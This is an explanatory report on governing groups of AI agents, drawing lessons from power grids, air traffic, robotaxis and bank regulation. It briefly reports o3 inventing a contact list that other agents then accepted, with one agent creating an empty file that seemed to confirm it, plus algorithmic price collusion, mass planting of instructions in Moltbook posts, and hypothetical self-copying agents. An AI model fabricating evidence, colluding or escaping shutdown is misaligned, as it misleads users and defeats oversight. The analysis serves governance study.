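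Failures at this tier often start with one agent's error, which others then accept. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several developers share an online workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked a Claude agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one.

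A mix of models did not prevent this. But a single operator ran the workspace, could see every file in it, and eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading false information.

An organisation with full control can still lack the people to use it. If 100 agents each request approval six times an hour, and each request takes a minute to review, the organisation needs ten reviewers who do nothing else. Reid and colleagues suggest approving low-risk, reversible actions automatically. They also recommend inserting known errors into the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch.

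A company can also leave this tier without changing anything itself. If it builds a customer-service agent to talk to people, and a customer sends an agent instead, the company is dealing with an agent it doesn't govern.

#### Several organisations under agreed rules

When organisations share a platform, power over the whole fleet depends on their agreement and the platform's software. The platform can set prices or quotas for a shared resource, or pause all activity when demand gets too high. It has less influence over the diversity of models in the fleet. Members often buy from the same few model providers, and no member can see what the others use unless the agreement requires them to disclose it.

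The members also have competing interests. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted pricing software. The programs could not communicate and were not language models. Such coordination benefits sellers at their customers' expense, so members have little reason to look for it. The agreement therefore has to require monitoring.

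Mistakes are harder to undo at this tier. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. A manager could cancel the order if both agents belonged to one company, but here the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

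#### Open environments

On the open internet, a company can limit what its own agents do and spend, and which other agents they deal with. It can't set a quota for everyone's agents or find out how varied the other agents are. Security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for agents, linked its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents per person. The number of agents that recommend a product there is therefore a poor guide to how many independent parties recommend it.

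Harmful instructions can also spread between agents whose owners have no relationship. Another assessment of Moltbook found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts for any agent that read them. A company that has tested its own agents thoroughly is still exposed to what other agents write.

### What current laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

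A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted, is the part that matters for fleets. The Commission describes it as relevant only to a limited number of providers, and the experts who led the drafting assumed about five to 15. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter could still indicate the norms that will shape expectations of developers worldwide.

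When providers look for systemic risks, the chapter says they must consider factors such as a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems, fail to coordinate with them or come into conflict with them, as well as its interactions with other systems in general. The four risks that the chapter specifies are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. None of these is by definition a failure of a group. A provider would therefore have to consider whether colluding agents could make a cyberattack worse, but it would examine a price cartel only if it had separately identified one as a systemic risk.

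Two other provisions affect fleets. One requires providers to test a model under conditions that match its expected use, including the software around it and the tools it can access. A provider that plans to sell a model as part of a team of agents would arguably have to test the team. The other limits which risks count as systemic to those specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The crowding in Johnson's experiment came from very small models, so similar crowding at a city's charging points would probably not count.

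Fleets may also run on older models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that affect people's access to services. These rules require risk management, automatic logging and human oversight. Because they apply to systems, they could plausibly cover a group of agents that one company supplies as a single product, though Kaptein and colleagues point out that regulators are still working out how to apply them to agents. Kaptein and colleagues give August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed the rules to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

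Outside the EU, the main documents are guidance. Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) comes from Australia's signals intelligence agency and its partners in the Five Eyes alliance, which includes the United States and the United Kingdom. Reid and colleagues list both as guidance on single agents, but they cite the Singapore framework for some controls that matter between agents, such as tagging data with its origin and keeping the tag as the data moves between agents.

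The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, and the government intends it to contribute to an international standard. The code cites indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, as one of the threats that justify a separate code for AI. On Moltbook, such instructions could spread from agent to agent. An industry standard, AIUC-1, has the most specific requirement for groups. According to Reid and colleagues, it requires logging the full chain of actions, which should include the messages that agents pass to one another.

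### Is the model the wrong unit?

An article in Social Europe criticises the AI Act for evaluating individual models, much as regulators once examined individual banks instead of the financial system. It also argues that liability is hard to assign when harm comes from thousands of interactions. Courts look for someone whose action caused the harm, but responsibility might lie with the user, the company that deployed the agent, the model's developer or whoever designed its rewards.

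Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz of the Cooperative AI Foundation made the best case for the European approach in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (2025). They called the Code the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interaction between agents, but only one part of what is needed. European standards bodies are working on standards to replace the Code by 2027, and these could add more specific tests of groups of agents.

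The Code's list of risk factors shows that European rules don't treat models purely in isolation, but providers may have to consider risks they can't control. Suppose agents built on three companies' models set prices in one marketplace. Each provider can test whether its own model tends to collude, but none can see all the prices or slow the agents down. The marketplace can do both, yet the safety chapter places no duties on it. Competition law fills part of this gap. However, it mainly targets agreements and contacts between firms, and the agents in Anthropic's experiment matched prices without either.

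Regulating model providers is still useful. A provider that runs a model on its own servers handles requests from many customers' agents, so it can see some patterns that no customer can, and it can limit or suspend access. It cannot see agents that use rival models or models that people have downloaded.

A law that applied to a fleet as a whole would also need someone to comply with it. A company's fleet has an owner and a shared platform has an operator, but a population of agents on the open internet has neither.

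### Duties that fall to nobody

In open environments, nobody is responsible for giving agents identities that others can check. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards for this are mature but no widely trusted issuer exists. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents but have no incentive to issue them to other agents, and people who run their own agents have no comparable issuer. Websites once had a similar problem, which Let's Encrypt largely solved by automatically issuing free security certificates. No organisation has the authority and funding to do the same for agents.

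No one can reliably cancel an agent's identity, because no central office can tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Current systems instead use credentials that expire quickly, which works badly for agents that run for a long time.

Without reliable identities, reputations are also easy to fake. An agent with a bad record can return under a new name or register several names that vouch for one another, as in the Sybil attacks described earlier.

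No one is responsible for shutting agents down, either. If an agent learned to copy itself and obtain its own computing power, no one would have the authority to stop every copy. A company can reduce this risk with spending caps and less capable models, but only for the agents it deploys. No one is required to keep the messages between agents readable to people or to watch the whole population for signs of collusion, and the infrastructure for such monitoring doesn't exist.

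Payment networks fill a small part of this gap. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. A payment network could apply rules to every agent that pays through it, but not to agents that only read, write or send messages. Reid and colleagues suggest a government-funded standards body for a general identity system, but no such body has taken on the task.

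## How are power grids, air traffic and robotaxis governed as collectives?

Some systems have an authority that can set rules for a whole population of machines, whereas nobody can set rules for every agent on the open internet. In each of the four systems below, a machine can pass every test that applies to it and still contribute to a collective failure.

| | What each unit has to do | What can go wrong together | Rule for the group | Who sees the whole |
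|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar inverters in Germany | Switch off when the grid has too much power | Gigawatts disconnect at once | Different switch-off points | Transmission operators |
| Car chargers in Britain | Charge outside peak hours by default | Thousands start in the same second | A random delay | Grid operators |
| Flights to a US airport | Have a sound aircraft, crew and flight plan | More flights arrive than can land | Departure times matched to landing slots | The national air traffic command centre |
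| Robotaxis in California | Complete test miles and have a safety case | Many cars need human help at once | Powers to shrink a fleet or its area | Each company, for its own cars; regulators get reports |

### Power grids

Continental Europe's grid runs at about 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second. The frequency rises when generators supply more power than people are using, and falls when they supply less.

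Solar panels feed the grid through inverters, which convert their output to alternating current. Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, traces the "50.2 hertz problem" to German rules from 2005 and 2006 that required inverters on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This is sensible for a single inverter, since a high frequency means the grid has too much power. Germany had very little solar power at the time, so it hardly mattered that every inverter would switch off at once.

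By 2011, about 9 gigawatts of solar power would have shut down abruptly if the grid frequency had reached 50.2 hertz in sunny weather, according to an Ecofys study cited in BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry. Continental Europe's grid operators size their fastest reserves to cover a sudden loss of only 3 gigawatts. An inverter that passed its test would have helped to cause the failure. DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, a case study by a testing company, recommends testing the system as well as its components.

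A simplified example shows why different thresholds help. Suppose the grid has a surplus of 2 gigawatts, so the frequency is rising. If all 9 gigawatts of solar power switch off at 50.2 hertz, the surplus becomes a shortage of 7 gigawatts. If we divide the installations equally among ten thresholds, each step removes only 0.9 gigawatts. The third step ends the surplus and leaves a shortage of 0.7 gigawatts, which the reserves can easily cover. The other seven groups stay connected.

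Germany made this variety compulsory in July 2012. According to Stadtwerke Flensburg's *technische Vorgaben für die SystemStabilitätsVerordnung (SysStabV)* (2012), the ordinance required existing inverters to be converted so that they would switch off at different frequencies. Local network operators had three years to do the work. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), a technical presentation, had estimated that about 315,000 installations would need converting, excluding rooftop systems of up to 10 kilowatts.

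One of FNN's proposed settings assigned thresholds to inverter types at random. If every inverter of one type gets the same threshold, all the inverters of a very popular type will still disconnect together, so whoever assigns the thresholds needs to know how much power each type supplies. In January 2013, the transmission operators, who run the high-voltage grid, completed a national list of the types to convert, according to their *System Stability Regulation* page.

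pv magazine (2014) reported that the upgrade of some 90,000 medium-sized installations had missed its May 2014 deadline because it involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers.

Newer inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, which solves the problem even if all the inverters are identical. In the example, each inverter would cut its output by 22%, removing the 2 gigawatt surplus. Clean Energy Wire reports that this behaviour has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has helped to stabilise the grid. Neither variety nor gradual reduction would help if someone could switch off all of one manufacturer's inverters remotely. Germany's cybersecurity agency has warned of possible Chinese interference, since China makes many of the inverters.

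#### Random delays for car chargers

Britain applies a similar idea to electric cars. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* encourage charging outside peak hours (8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays) through default charging hours, which owners can override. But the rule would create a sudden surge in demand if thousands of chargers all started at 10 p.m.

Regulation 11 therefore requires every charger to be capable of a random delay of up to 30 minutes, chosen afresh each time. The maximum can be changed remotely. In practice the delay is up to ten minutes, according to *Smart charge point regulations explained*, a page by the charger manufacturer myenergi.

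Suppose 100,000 cars each draw 7 kilowatts. Without a delay, demand jumps by 700 megawatts at once. With delays spread evenly over ten minutes, it rises by a little over 1 megawatt a second, which gives generators time to respond, but demand still ends up 700 megawatts higher. Chargers that let an outside company adjust their timing to suit the grid are exempt, which makes sense because that company can coordinate them directly.

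#### What carries over to AI agents

An operator can use the same methods for a fleet of agents. Engineers already add random delays to repeated requests. The harness could also give each agent a different threshold for leaving a busy server, like the private random numbers in the two-server experiment. One company can make this change with a software update, whereas Germany had to convert hundreds of thousands of installations. If many companies run the agents, somebody has to persuade all of them to install the update.

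Agents that compete for a resource may also have a reason to skip the delay. A car that starts charging eight minutes late will usually still be ready by morning, but an agent that waits eight minutes may find that others have taken the last place. Because agents can message one another, a group could agree to ignore the delay and get ahead of everyone else. A server could prevent this by collecting requests for a short time and then accepting them in random order.

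Each inverter can also measure the grid's frequency, which immediately shows whether the whole system has too much or too little power. Agents that share a server often have no such signal, or only an outdated one.

### Air traffic

An airliner may take off if the aircraft is airworthy, the crew is qualified and the flight plan is in order. These checks cover one flight at a time. They don't establish whether the destination airport will have room for the plane, which depends on how many other flights arrive at the same time.

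In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) monitors total demand from a national command centre, using the airlines' schedules and an estimate of how many flights can land at each airport per hour. If fog or a closed runway is likely to reduce an airport's capacity below demand, the centre can start a ground delay programme. The centre then assigns each flight a landing slot and subtracts the expected flying time to set its take-off time.

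In a hypothetical example, a flight can normally land at an airport every two minutes, but fog reduces the rate to one every four minutes. Two airlines, North and South, have three flights each. The FAA assigns landing slots in the order of the original schedule, a rule called ration by schedule.

| Flight | Scheduled landing | Assigned slot | Delay | Slot after South cancels S1 | New delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
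| N1 | 9:00 | 9:00 | 0 min | 9:00 | 0 min |
| S1 | 9:02 | 9:04 | 2 min | – | – |
| N2 | 9:04 | 9:08 | 4 min | 9:04 | 0 min |
| S2 | 9:06 | 9:12 | 6 min | 9:08 | 2 min |
| N3 | 9:08 | 9:16 | 8 min | 9:16 | 8 min |
| S3 | 9:10 | 9:20 | 10 min | 9:12 | 2 min |
| Total | | | 30 min | | 12 min |

The programme doesn't shorten the total delay of 30 minutes. Without it, the flights could still have landed only every four minutes, but they would have spent the delay circling, which burns fuel and adds to the controllers' work.

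Airlines can rearrange their own flights within the slots they hold. If N3 carries many connecting passengers, North can give it the 9:08 slot and move N2 to 9:16. N3 then lands on time, and North's total delay remains 12 minutes. The FAA doesn't need to know which flight matters more or put a price on either.

The last two columns show what happens if South cancels S1. South can't use the 9:04 slot, because its next flight isn't due until 9:06. The FAA therefore moves N2 into it and gives South N2's old slot at 9:08. South puts S2 there, which frees the 9:12 slot for S3. This procedure is called compression.

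If the FAA had moved every later flight up in the queue, total delay would also have been 12 minutes, but South would have had eight of those minutes instead of the four it has with compression. South therefore gains by reporting the cancellation, and North also gains, because its delay falls from 12 minutes to eight. Before the FAA and the airlines reformed the system in the 1990s, an airline that reported a cancellation or a long delay could lose its slot. Airlines therefore had a reason not to report them, and slots went unused.

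The allocation depends on a weather forecast. If the fog lifts early, the runway may stand idle, because flights still waiting in distant cities can't arrive in time to use it. If the fog lasts longer than expected, flights have to circle after all.

#### What carries over to AI agents

A company that runs several teams' agents on the same servers could use much the same method. It could assign places on the servers by schedule, let each team swap its own jobs, and reward teams that give up places early. The company would need to know only how many places it had, and the teams would decide which jobs were urgent.

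However, an airline needs an aircraft and a crew for every flight, so it can't cheaply fill the schedule to get more slots. Copies of an agent cost very little, so a queue of agents is as vulnerable to Sybil attacks as a lottery is. A scheduler for agents would therefore have to ration places in the queue by team or paying customer, and be able to tell customers apart.

Airlines also publish their schedules months ahead, while an agent may decide that it needs a server only a second before it asks for one. Server capacity can also be harder to predict than airport capacity. The FAA can forecast fog and count runways, but an operator may not know that a server has recovered until an agent tries it. Reserving a few places for such trials would help, but some would be wasted.

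### Robotaxis

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether robotaxis may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Under the DMV's current rules, a manufacturer of ordinary-sized cars must complete at least 50,000 test miles and describe its safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the cars are safe.

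On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. They passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

In a filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable difficulties in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to the remote assistance staff rose well above normal and answers took longer. Some cars waited at intersections for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

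The shared staff were the scarce resource. In another invented example, 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal evening the cars send 30 a minute and rarely wait long. If a power cut raises this to 50, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant. Each car drives as well as before, but the power cut makes many cars unsure at once, when they would usually become unsure at different times.

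Waymo acknowledged that it had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and needed to adapt them to its current scale. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Some robotaxis also blocked others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that remote assistance may treat each car as independent. If so, it could waste time on a car that can't move until the one in front does.

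#### How much disruption was there?

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, Waymo's staff or others had to move it manually. The count is an imperfect measure of the failure because it includes stops caused by ordinary traffic. Since it counts stops rather than cars, the SFCTA, a San Francisco transport authority, seems mistaken in saying that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

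*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, because ending new rides didn't clear the cars already in the streets.

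The city considers these figures incomplete, since its staff were dealing with the emergency and had little time to record incidents. It also can't see the detailed stoppage data that Waymo gives the commission, because Waymo claims confidentiality. According to the SFCTA, Waymo declined at a March 2026 hearing to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car.

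Since the power cut, Waymo has added an alert for spikes in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark an area as having no power, so that cars there ask for help less often. This should reduce the backlog in another power cut, but it also means people check fewer decisions in unusual conditions. Other emergencies could overload the staff in different ways. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

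#### What can California restrict?

When the commission allowed Waymo to start commercial service in San Francisco in 2023, it set no limits on area, hours or fleet size, as the SFMTA complained at the time. The state has since adopted rules that allow it to impose such limits, announced in April in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

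California DMV's *Order to Adopt* allows the DMV to reduce the number of cars a company runs each day in a given area, shrink the area where they may drive, shorten their hours or require a person on board. The DMV must normally give 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard. The company can ask for a hearing, but an immediate restriction stays in force while the company waits.

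Under other rules, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. If an official declares an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. But a stuck car can't leave. During the December power cut, dispatchers twice told companies to keep away from a fire, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew. The DMV's summary of its rules for remote staff covers licences, permits and training, but not how many staff a fleet needs.

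On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three of the cars had entered the same closed construction zone. Restricting the whole fleet is reasonable if the cars share the software that made the mistake. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

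The division of powers can still make a collective problem hard to raise. A San Diego transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion, citing the December power cut. In August 2026 the commission's staff set the objection aside, partly because road safety is the DMV's responsibility. The DMV had approved the larger area a month before the power cut. The staff did ask Waymo to explain how it would protect riders during major disruptions. In a separate proceeding on broader policy, San Francisco has asked for emergency plans whose requirements grow with fleet size.

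#### What carries over to AI agents

Agents that stop to ask a person for approval also depend on shared staff. The earlier estimate of ten reviewers for 100 agents assumed that requests arrive evenly. If a database fails and all 100 agents ask in the same minute, and each request takes a minute to review, the last agent waits ten minutes. An operator could watch for sudden increases in requests, as Waymo now does, and test in advance what happens when every agent asks at once. Waiting is often less harmful for an agent than for a car in an intersection, unless the agent has locked a file that others need.

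Fleet permits are harder to apply to AI agents. California can count a company's cars, and each must be on a California road to cause a traffic jam there. A company can start a thousand more agents in seconds and run them on servers in another country. No regulator issues permits for fleets of agents or sees the total demand that different companies' agents place on a shared service.

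## What changed when regulators stopped judging banks one at a time?

Bank regulators have powers that nobody has over fleets of AI agents on the open internet. They license every bank and require each one to report what it owns and owes. Until the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, regulators used these powers mainly to keep each bank sound, on the theory that a system of sound banks would be sound too.

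Seven years before the crisis, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000) argued that this theory was incomplete. Crockett ran the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. He called the supervision of single banks microprudential and the supervision of the whole system macroprudential. He argued that supervisors who try to prevent every failure protect badly run banks, even though an occasional failure does little harm. They may also miss the larger danger, because a step that keeps one bank safe can hurt the economy if every bank takes it. For example, a bank will naturally tighten its lending standards in a recession, but if all banks do so, the recession deepens and more of their borrowers default.

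More data on single banks would not have solved this. BIS's *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004) pointed out that adding up figures from individual institutions doesn't show how the institutions affect one another.

### When a prudent sale hurts everyone

*A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation* (Hanson, Kashyap and Stein, 2011) illustrates the problem using a simple bank with $100 of assets and $6 of capital. Capital is what the owners would have left after the bank paid its debts, so it absorbs losses before depositors do. The regulator requires capital of 6% of assets because the assets lose more than that in only 0.5% of quarters.

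If the bank loses $2, it has $4 of capital and $98 of assets, a ratio of 4.1%. It can get back to 6% by raising $2 from investors, or by selling about $31 of assets and repaying debt, since $4 is 6% of $66.67. A microprudential regulator doesn't mind which the bank chooses, because either makes it as safe as before.

Selling works if only one bank is in trouble and others can buy. But suppose many banks own the same assets, suffer the same loss and sell together, lowering prices by another 3%. Even if we ignore the loss on what it sold, each bank loses $2 on the $66.67 of assets it kept. That leaves it with $2 of capital and a ratio of 3.1%, lower than before it sold anything. To reach 6% it would have to sell again, until it had only $33 of assets left.

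Borrowers suffer as well, because a bank that can earn 20% by buying assets that others are dumping will want a similar return on new loans.

Hanson and colleagues also explain why banks don't avoid this on their own. Once a bank is in trouble, much of the benefit of new capital goes to its creditors, so its shareholders would rather sell assets than raise capital. In good times, borrowing is cheaper than raising capital, and a bank that borrows heavily does not pay for the losses its later sales would impose on other banks.

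### Diversification and joint failure

A sale does the most damage when banks own the same assets, and ordinary prudence leads them to diversify into the same ones. Wagner (2010) showed in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* that diversification makes each bank less likely to fail but makes joint failure more likely.

Suppose two assets have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A bank fails if its assets are worth less than 0.2. If one bank holds only the first asset and another holds only the second, each fails 20% of the time, and both fail at once 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

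Now let each bank hold half of each asset. A bank fails if the two values add up to less than 0.4, which has a probability of 0.4²/2, or 8%. Each bank looks much safer. But the banks are now identical, so they always fail together, and the chance of joint failure has doubled from 4% to 8%.

Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, give formulas that also cover partial swaps.

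| Share of its asset each bank swaps | Each bank fails | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 28.9% | 4.4% |
| 30% | 9.5% | 13.3% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Whether the doubling matters depends on how much worse a joint failure is than a single one. If a single failure costs 1 and a joint failure costs k, the average cost is 0.32 + 0.04k for the specialised banks and 0.08k for the identical banks. Specialisation is therefore better only if a joint failure costs more than eight times as much as a single one. A 30% swap is better than either extreme if k is between about 3.3 and 14, because the early part of the swap provides most of the safety and the end of it adds much of the similarity. This fits Wagner's conclusion that full diversification is no longer best once a joint failure costs more than the individual failures combined.

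Cadenas and colleagues accept the arithmetic but object to the measure of risk. Banks usually use value at risk, the loss that a bank has only a small chance, such as 1%, of exceeding. In the model, diversification generally lowers each bank's value at risk. It also doesn't raise the risk to the two banks' combined assets, as long as both swap the same share. A regulator who relied on value at risk would therefore encourage diversification.

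However, the combined figure leaves out what Wagner was measuring. Swapping assets doesn't change the banks' total, which falls below 0.4 in 8% of cases either way. If the banks are specialised, one of them survives in half of those cases and can go on lending, but if they are identical, both fail in all of them.

### How the new tools work

Borio, a BIS economist, distinguishes between how risk builds up over time and how it is distributed across institutions at a given time. Capital surcharges address the second. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores large banks on their size, their links to other institutions, how hard they would be to replace, their complexity and their cross-border business. A bank's score is its average share of the sample total across these five equally weighted categories. A bank with a 2% share in every category scores 200 points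 and must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. A bank with a 3% share in every category scores 300 and must hold an extra 1.5%. The highest surcharge in the standard scale is 3.5%.

This score measures how large a bank's role is but not how similar it is to other banks. If a hundred small banks all held Wagner's half-and-half mix, none would face a surcharge.

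CoVaR, which the economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed, does take similarity into account. It is the value at risk of the whole system when one particular bank is in distress, meaning that the bank's loss equals its own value at risk. At the 1% level,

P(system's loss > CoVaR, given that the bank is in distress) = 1%.

The bank's contribution, ΔCoVaR, is this figure minus the same figure when the bank is having a typical week. If losses follow a normal distribution,

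ΔCoVaR = 2.33 × ρ × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between the bank's losses and the system's, and σ is the standard deviation of the system's losses. If σ is 2% and ρ is 0.6, the system's value at risk is 2.8 percentage points higher when the bank is in distress. Researchers have used the method to rank banks, for example in *Identifying the systemically important banks of Turkey with the CoVaR method*.

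The main criticism is that CoVaR measures association, not cause. A small bank whose losses follow the market can score as high as a large bank whose losses cause the market to fall. Adrian and Brunnermeier defend this feature, because many small funds with the same positions can be dangerous together even if none matters alone.

Countercyclical buffers deal with changes in risk over time. Crockett observed that the usual indicators of risk are lowest near the peak of a boom, when the danger is greatest, so banks should build up defences in good years. Under the Basel guide, a country compares its ratio of credit to GDP with the long-term trend. If the ratio is no more than 2 percentage points above trend, the buffer is zero. It then rises in a straight line to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at 10 points above trend, so a gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%. Regulators can depart from the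 guide. In a downturn, they lower the buffer so banks can absorb losses without selling assets.

These buffers are small compared with what Hanson and colleagues calculated in a 2010 draft of their paper. In a crisis, investors may refuse to fund a bank with capital below about 8%, whatever the regulator allows. A bank that has to absorb losses of 4% without selling assets therefore needs 12% in good times. The International Monetary Fund estimated that US banks' losses from 2007 to 2010 were closer to 7% of assets, which would imply a need for 15%.

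In a stress test, regulators estimate how banks would fare in an imagined recession or crash. In 2009, the United States tested its major banks at the same time and gave each a dollar target for new capital, which for Bank of America was $33.9 billion. A bank can raise its ratio of capital to assets by shrinking, but shrinking doesn't help it meet a dollar target. A test that calculates each bank's losses from a fixed scenario can still miss the spiral of sales. The Bank of England has since run exercises with several rounds, in which firms learn what others would do and then respond.

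Trading halts require the least information, because nobody has to work out which traders caused a fall in prices. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, US stock markets normally pause for 15 minutes. They pause again at 13% and close for the day at 20%.

### Have the tools worked?

Central bankers think the reforms helped. In an April speech summarised by investingLive (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said the system had stayed stable through a pandemic, wars and energy crises largely because banks now hold more capital and liquid assets. In July, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee found that the UK system had remained resilient, although some vulnerabilities had grown, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). This is weak evidence for any particular tool, because the Bank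 is judging the results of tools it runs itself, and because governments and central banks also supported companies and markets on a huge scale in 2020.

Spain is a better test, because from 2000 it made banks set aside more money in good years to cover losses in bad ones. *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2017) found that an extra percentage point of buffer before the crisis increased credit to firms by about 9 percentage points during the crisis. Firms also kept more of their workers. But the buffers were too small to cover the losses when the property market collapsed, and in 2012 Spain needed European loans to rescue some of its banks.

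Two bank collapses in March 2023 count against the surcharges. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the international list of systemically important banks, but when it failed, the US authorities guaranteed all its deposits to stop panic from spreading. Credit Suisse, which was on the list and held the extra capital, still collapsed days later, and the Swiss authorities arranged its takeover by UBS.

A trading halt can encourage the selling it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if shares fell 5% and closed the market for the day if they fell 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. A common explanation is that traders rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from doing so.

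Risk can also move to where the rules don't apply, and Breeden warned in her April speech that it had shifted to less regulated and less transparent parts of finance. Kress and Zhang (2024), in *The Macroprudential Myth*, dispute that the reforms were really macroprudential. One reason to take this seriously is that surcharges and buffers are still capital requirements on individual banks, even though regulators now set them with the whole financial system in mind.

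### What do financial authorities say about AI?

Financial authorities worry that trading systems built on similar models and data will buy and sell together. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* reports this concern and the Bank's view that AI could also reduce herding by giving firms better risk management and more individual strategies. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, listed market correlations among the main AI-related vulnerabilities in a November 2024 report.

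In April, Breeden told Parliament that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the system, but that risks could increase quickly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In June, Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research (*Agents of change*, 2026).

The available evidence on how AI agents would behave in a crisis is mixed and comes from simulations. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI agents decide whether to withdraw money from an investment fund that others might also be leaving. Agents that learned by trial and error coordinated well but were prone to extreme runs. Language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

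*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models made more rational decisions than people and relied more on their own information than on what others had done. However, an instruction to maximise profit could lead them to herd.

A low tendency to copy others is only partly reassuring, because a crowd can also form without copying, as it did in the two-server experiment. Traders who use the same model and the same news could likewise all sell at once.

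The Bank of England is working with the BIS and Germany's central bank on simulations to find out which features of agents cause herding. It is also including AI scenarios in its broader stress testing. Breeden has raised the possibility of giving trading agents objectives that include the public interest, and of a market-wide switch to stop trading if faulty models caused a crash.

### Would the tools work on AI agents?

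Each tool has a rough counterpart for a fleet.

| Tool for banks | Counterpart for AI agents | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Surcharge | Stricter limits on customers that run a large share of the agents | Customers can spread agents over many accounts |
| Countercyclical buffer | Spare computing capacity, released in a surge | Idle machines cost money, and competitors may keep none |
| System-wide stress test | A trial in which a copy of the fleet faces a sudden outage | The trial leaves out other organisations' agents |
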